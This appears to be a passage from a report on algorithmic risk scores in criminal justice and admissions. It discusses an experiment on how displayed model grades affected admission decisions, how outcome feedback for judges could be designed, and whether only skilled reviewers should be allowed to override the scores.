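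Even a precise-looking risk score depends on choices the model's developers made. Two models can be equally accurate overall and still rank the same person differently. If a reviewer knew that another reasonable model would score the 24 per cent case at 30 per cent, she might treat the two cases as tied and look for something else to separate them.

The best evidence from outside policing and courts on how much the displayed score matters comes from college admissions. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They trained two similarly accurate models on slightly different years of past decisions. Each model graded every applicant from 1 to 10, and the admissions officers saw one model's grade, chosen at random. The models gave different grades to 73 per cent of applicants.

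Among those applicants, seeing the higher grade raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the effect could easily be zero. The researchers say their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. But only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in, so an effect of that size would raise an applicant's chance of admission by roughly a quarter.

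The experiment can't show whether the officers ignored the score or used it but discounted small differences. They also had essays and recommendation letters to read, and the university presented the score as a rough guide with no cutoffs. A bail judge who sees a "detain" label has much less information and more reason to fear blame.

The officers also never saw how uncertain a grade was. The experiment varies which of two scores people see, so it doesn't show whether a probability or a range would help them more than a label. The trials in Dane County and Utah don't show this either, because they varied whether judges saw the PSA at all.

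### Feedback on outcomes

Feedback could correct mistaken beliefs, such as the low-skill bail judges' idea that an out-of-state address is a strong warning sign. It would have to compare defendants with the same score. For example, a judge might learn that 15 per cent of those from out of state missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14 per cent of the rest.

Badly designed feedback could also make judges harsher. If a court reports only how many released defendants got into trouble, a judge can improve her figures by detaining more people. A fair report would compare her results with those expected if she had released the same share of defendants, starting with those the score rated least risky. That comparison requires the statistical methods described earlier and several years of cases.

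*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* suggests giving judges quicker feedback by showing them where they disagree with each other. Two magistrates who learned that they treat young defendants very differently could discuss why. This might make them more consistent, but without data on outcomes, neither would know which of them should change. The main studies of real courts and police forces did not test either kind of feedback.

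### Discretion for reviewers with a good record

If skilled judges' overrides help and other judges' overrides do harm, a court could let only the skilled judges depart from the score. But they are hard to identify, as a rough calculation shows. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study each heard about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants. If 16 per cent of 500 people miss court or are arrested, chance alone could easily move the figure by three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between judges and the algorithm.

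Halving that margin of error would take four times as many cases, and the judge may retire or change her habits before she has heard that many. Courts that hear fewer cases would have even less data. A judge who loses the power to override also stops making the decisions that could show she has improved.

Taking discretion from individual judges would raise legal objections too, since the law usually gives every judge on a court the same authority. A police force has more freedom and could send doubtful cases to the officers whose past grades had predicted best, or have two officers grade each case separately and look again where they disagree. The English evidence suggests that officers' skill differs enough to make this worth trying, but those studies did not change who made the decisions. A force could begin by randomly assigning doubtful cases to either the usual officer or one with a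 strong record, then compare how often cases graded high were followed by another attack, after allowing for any protection the victims received.
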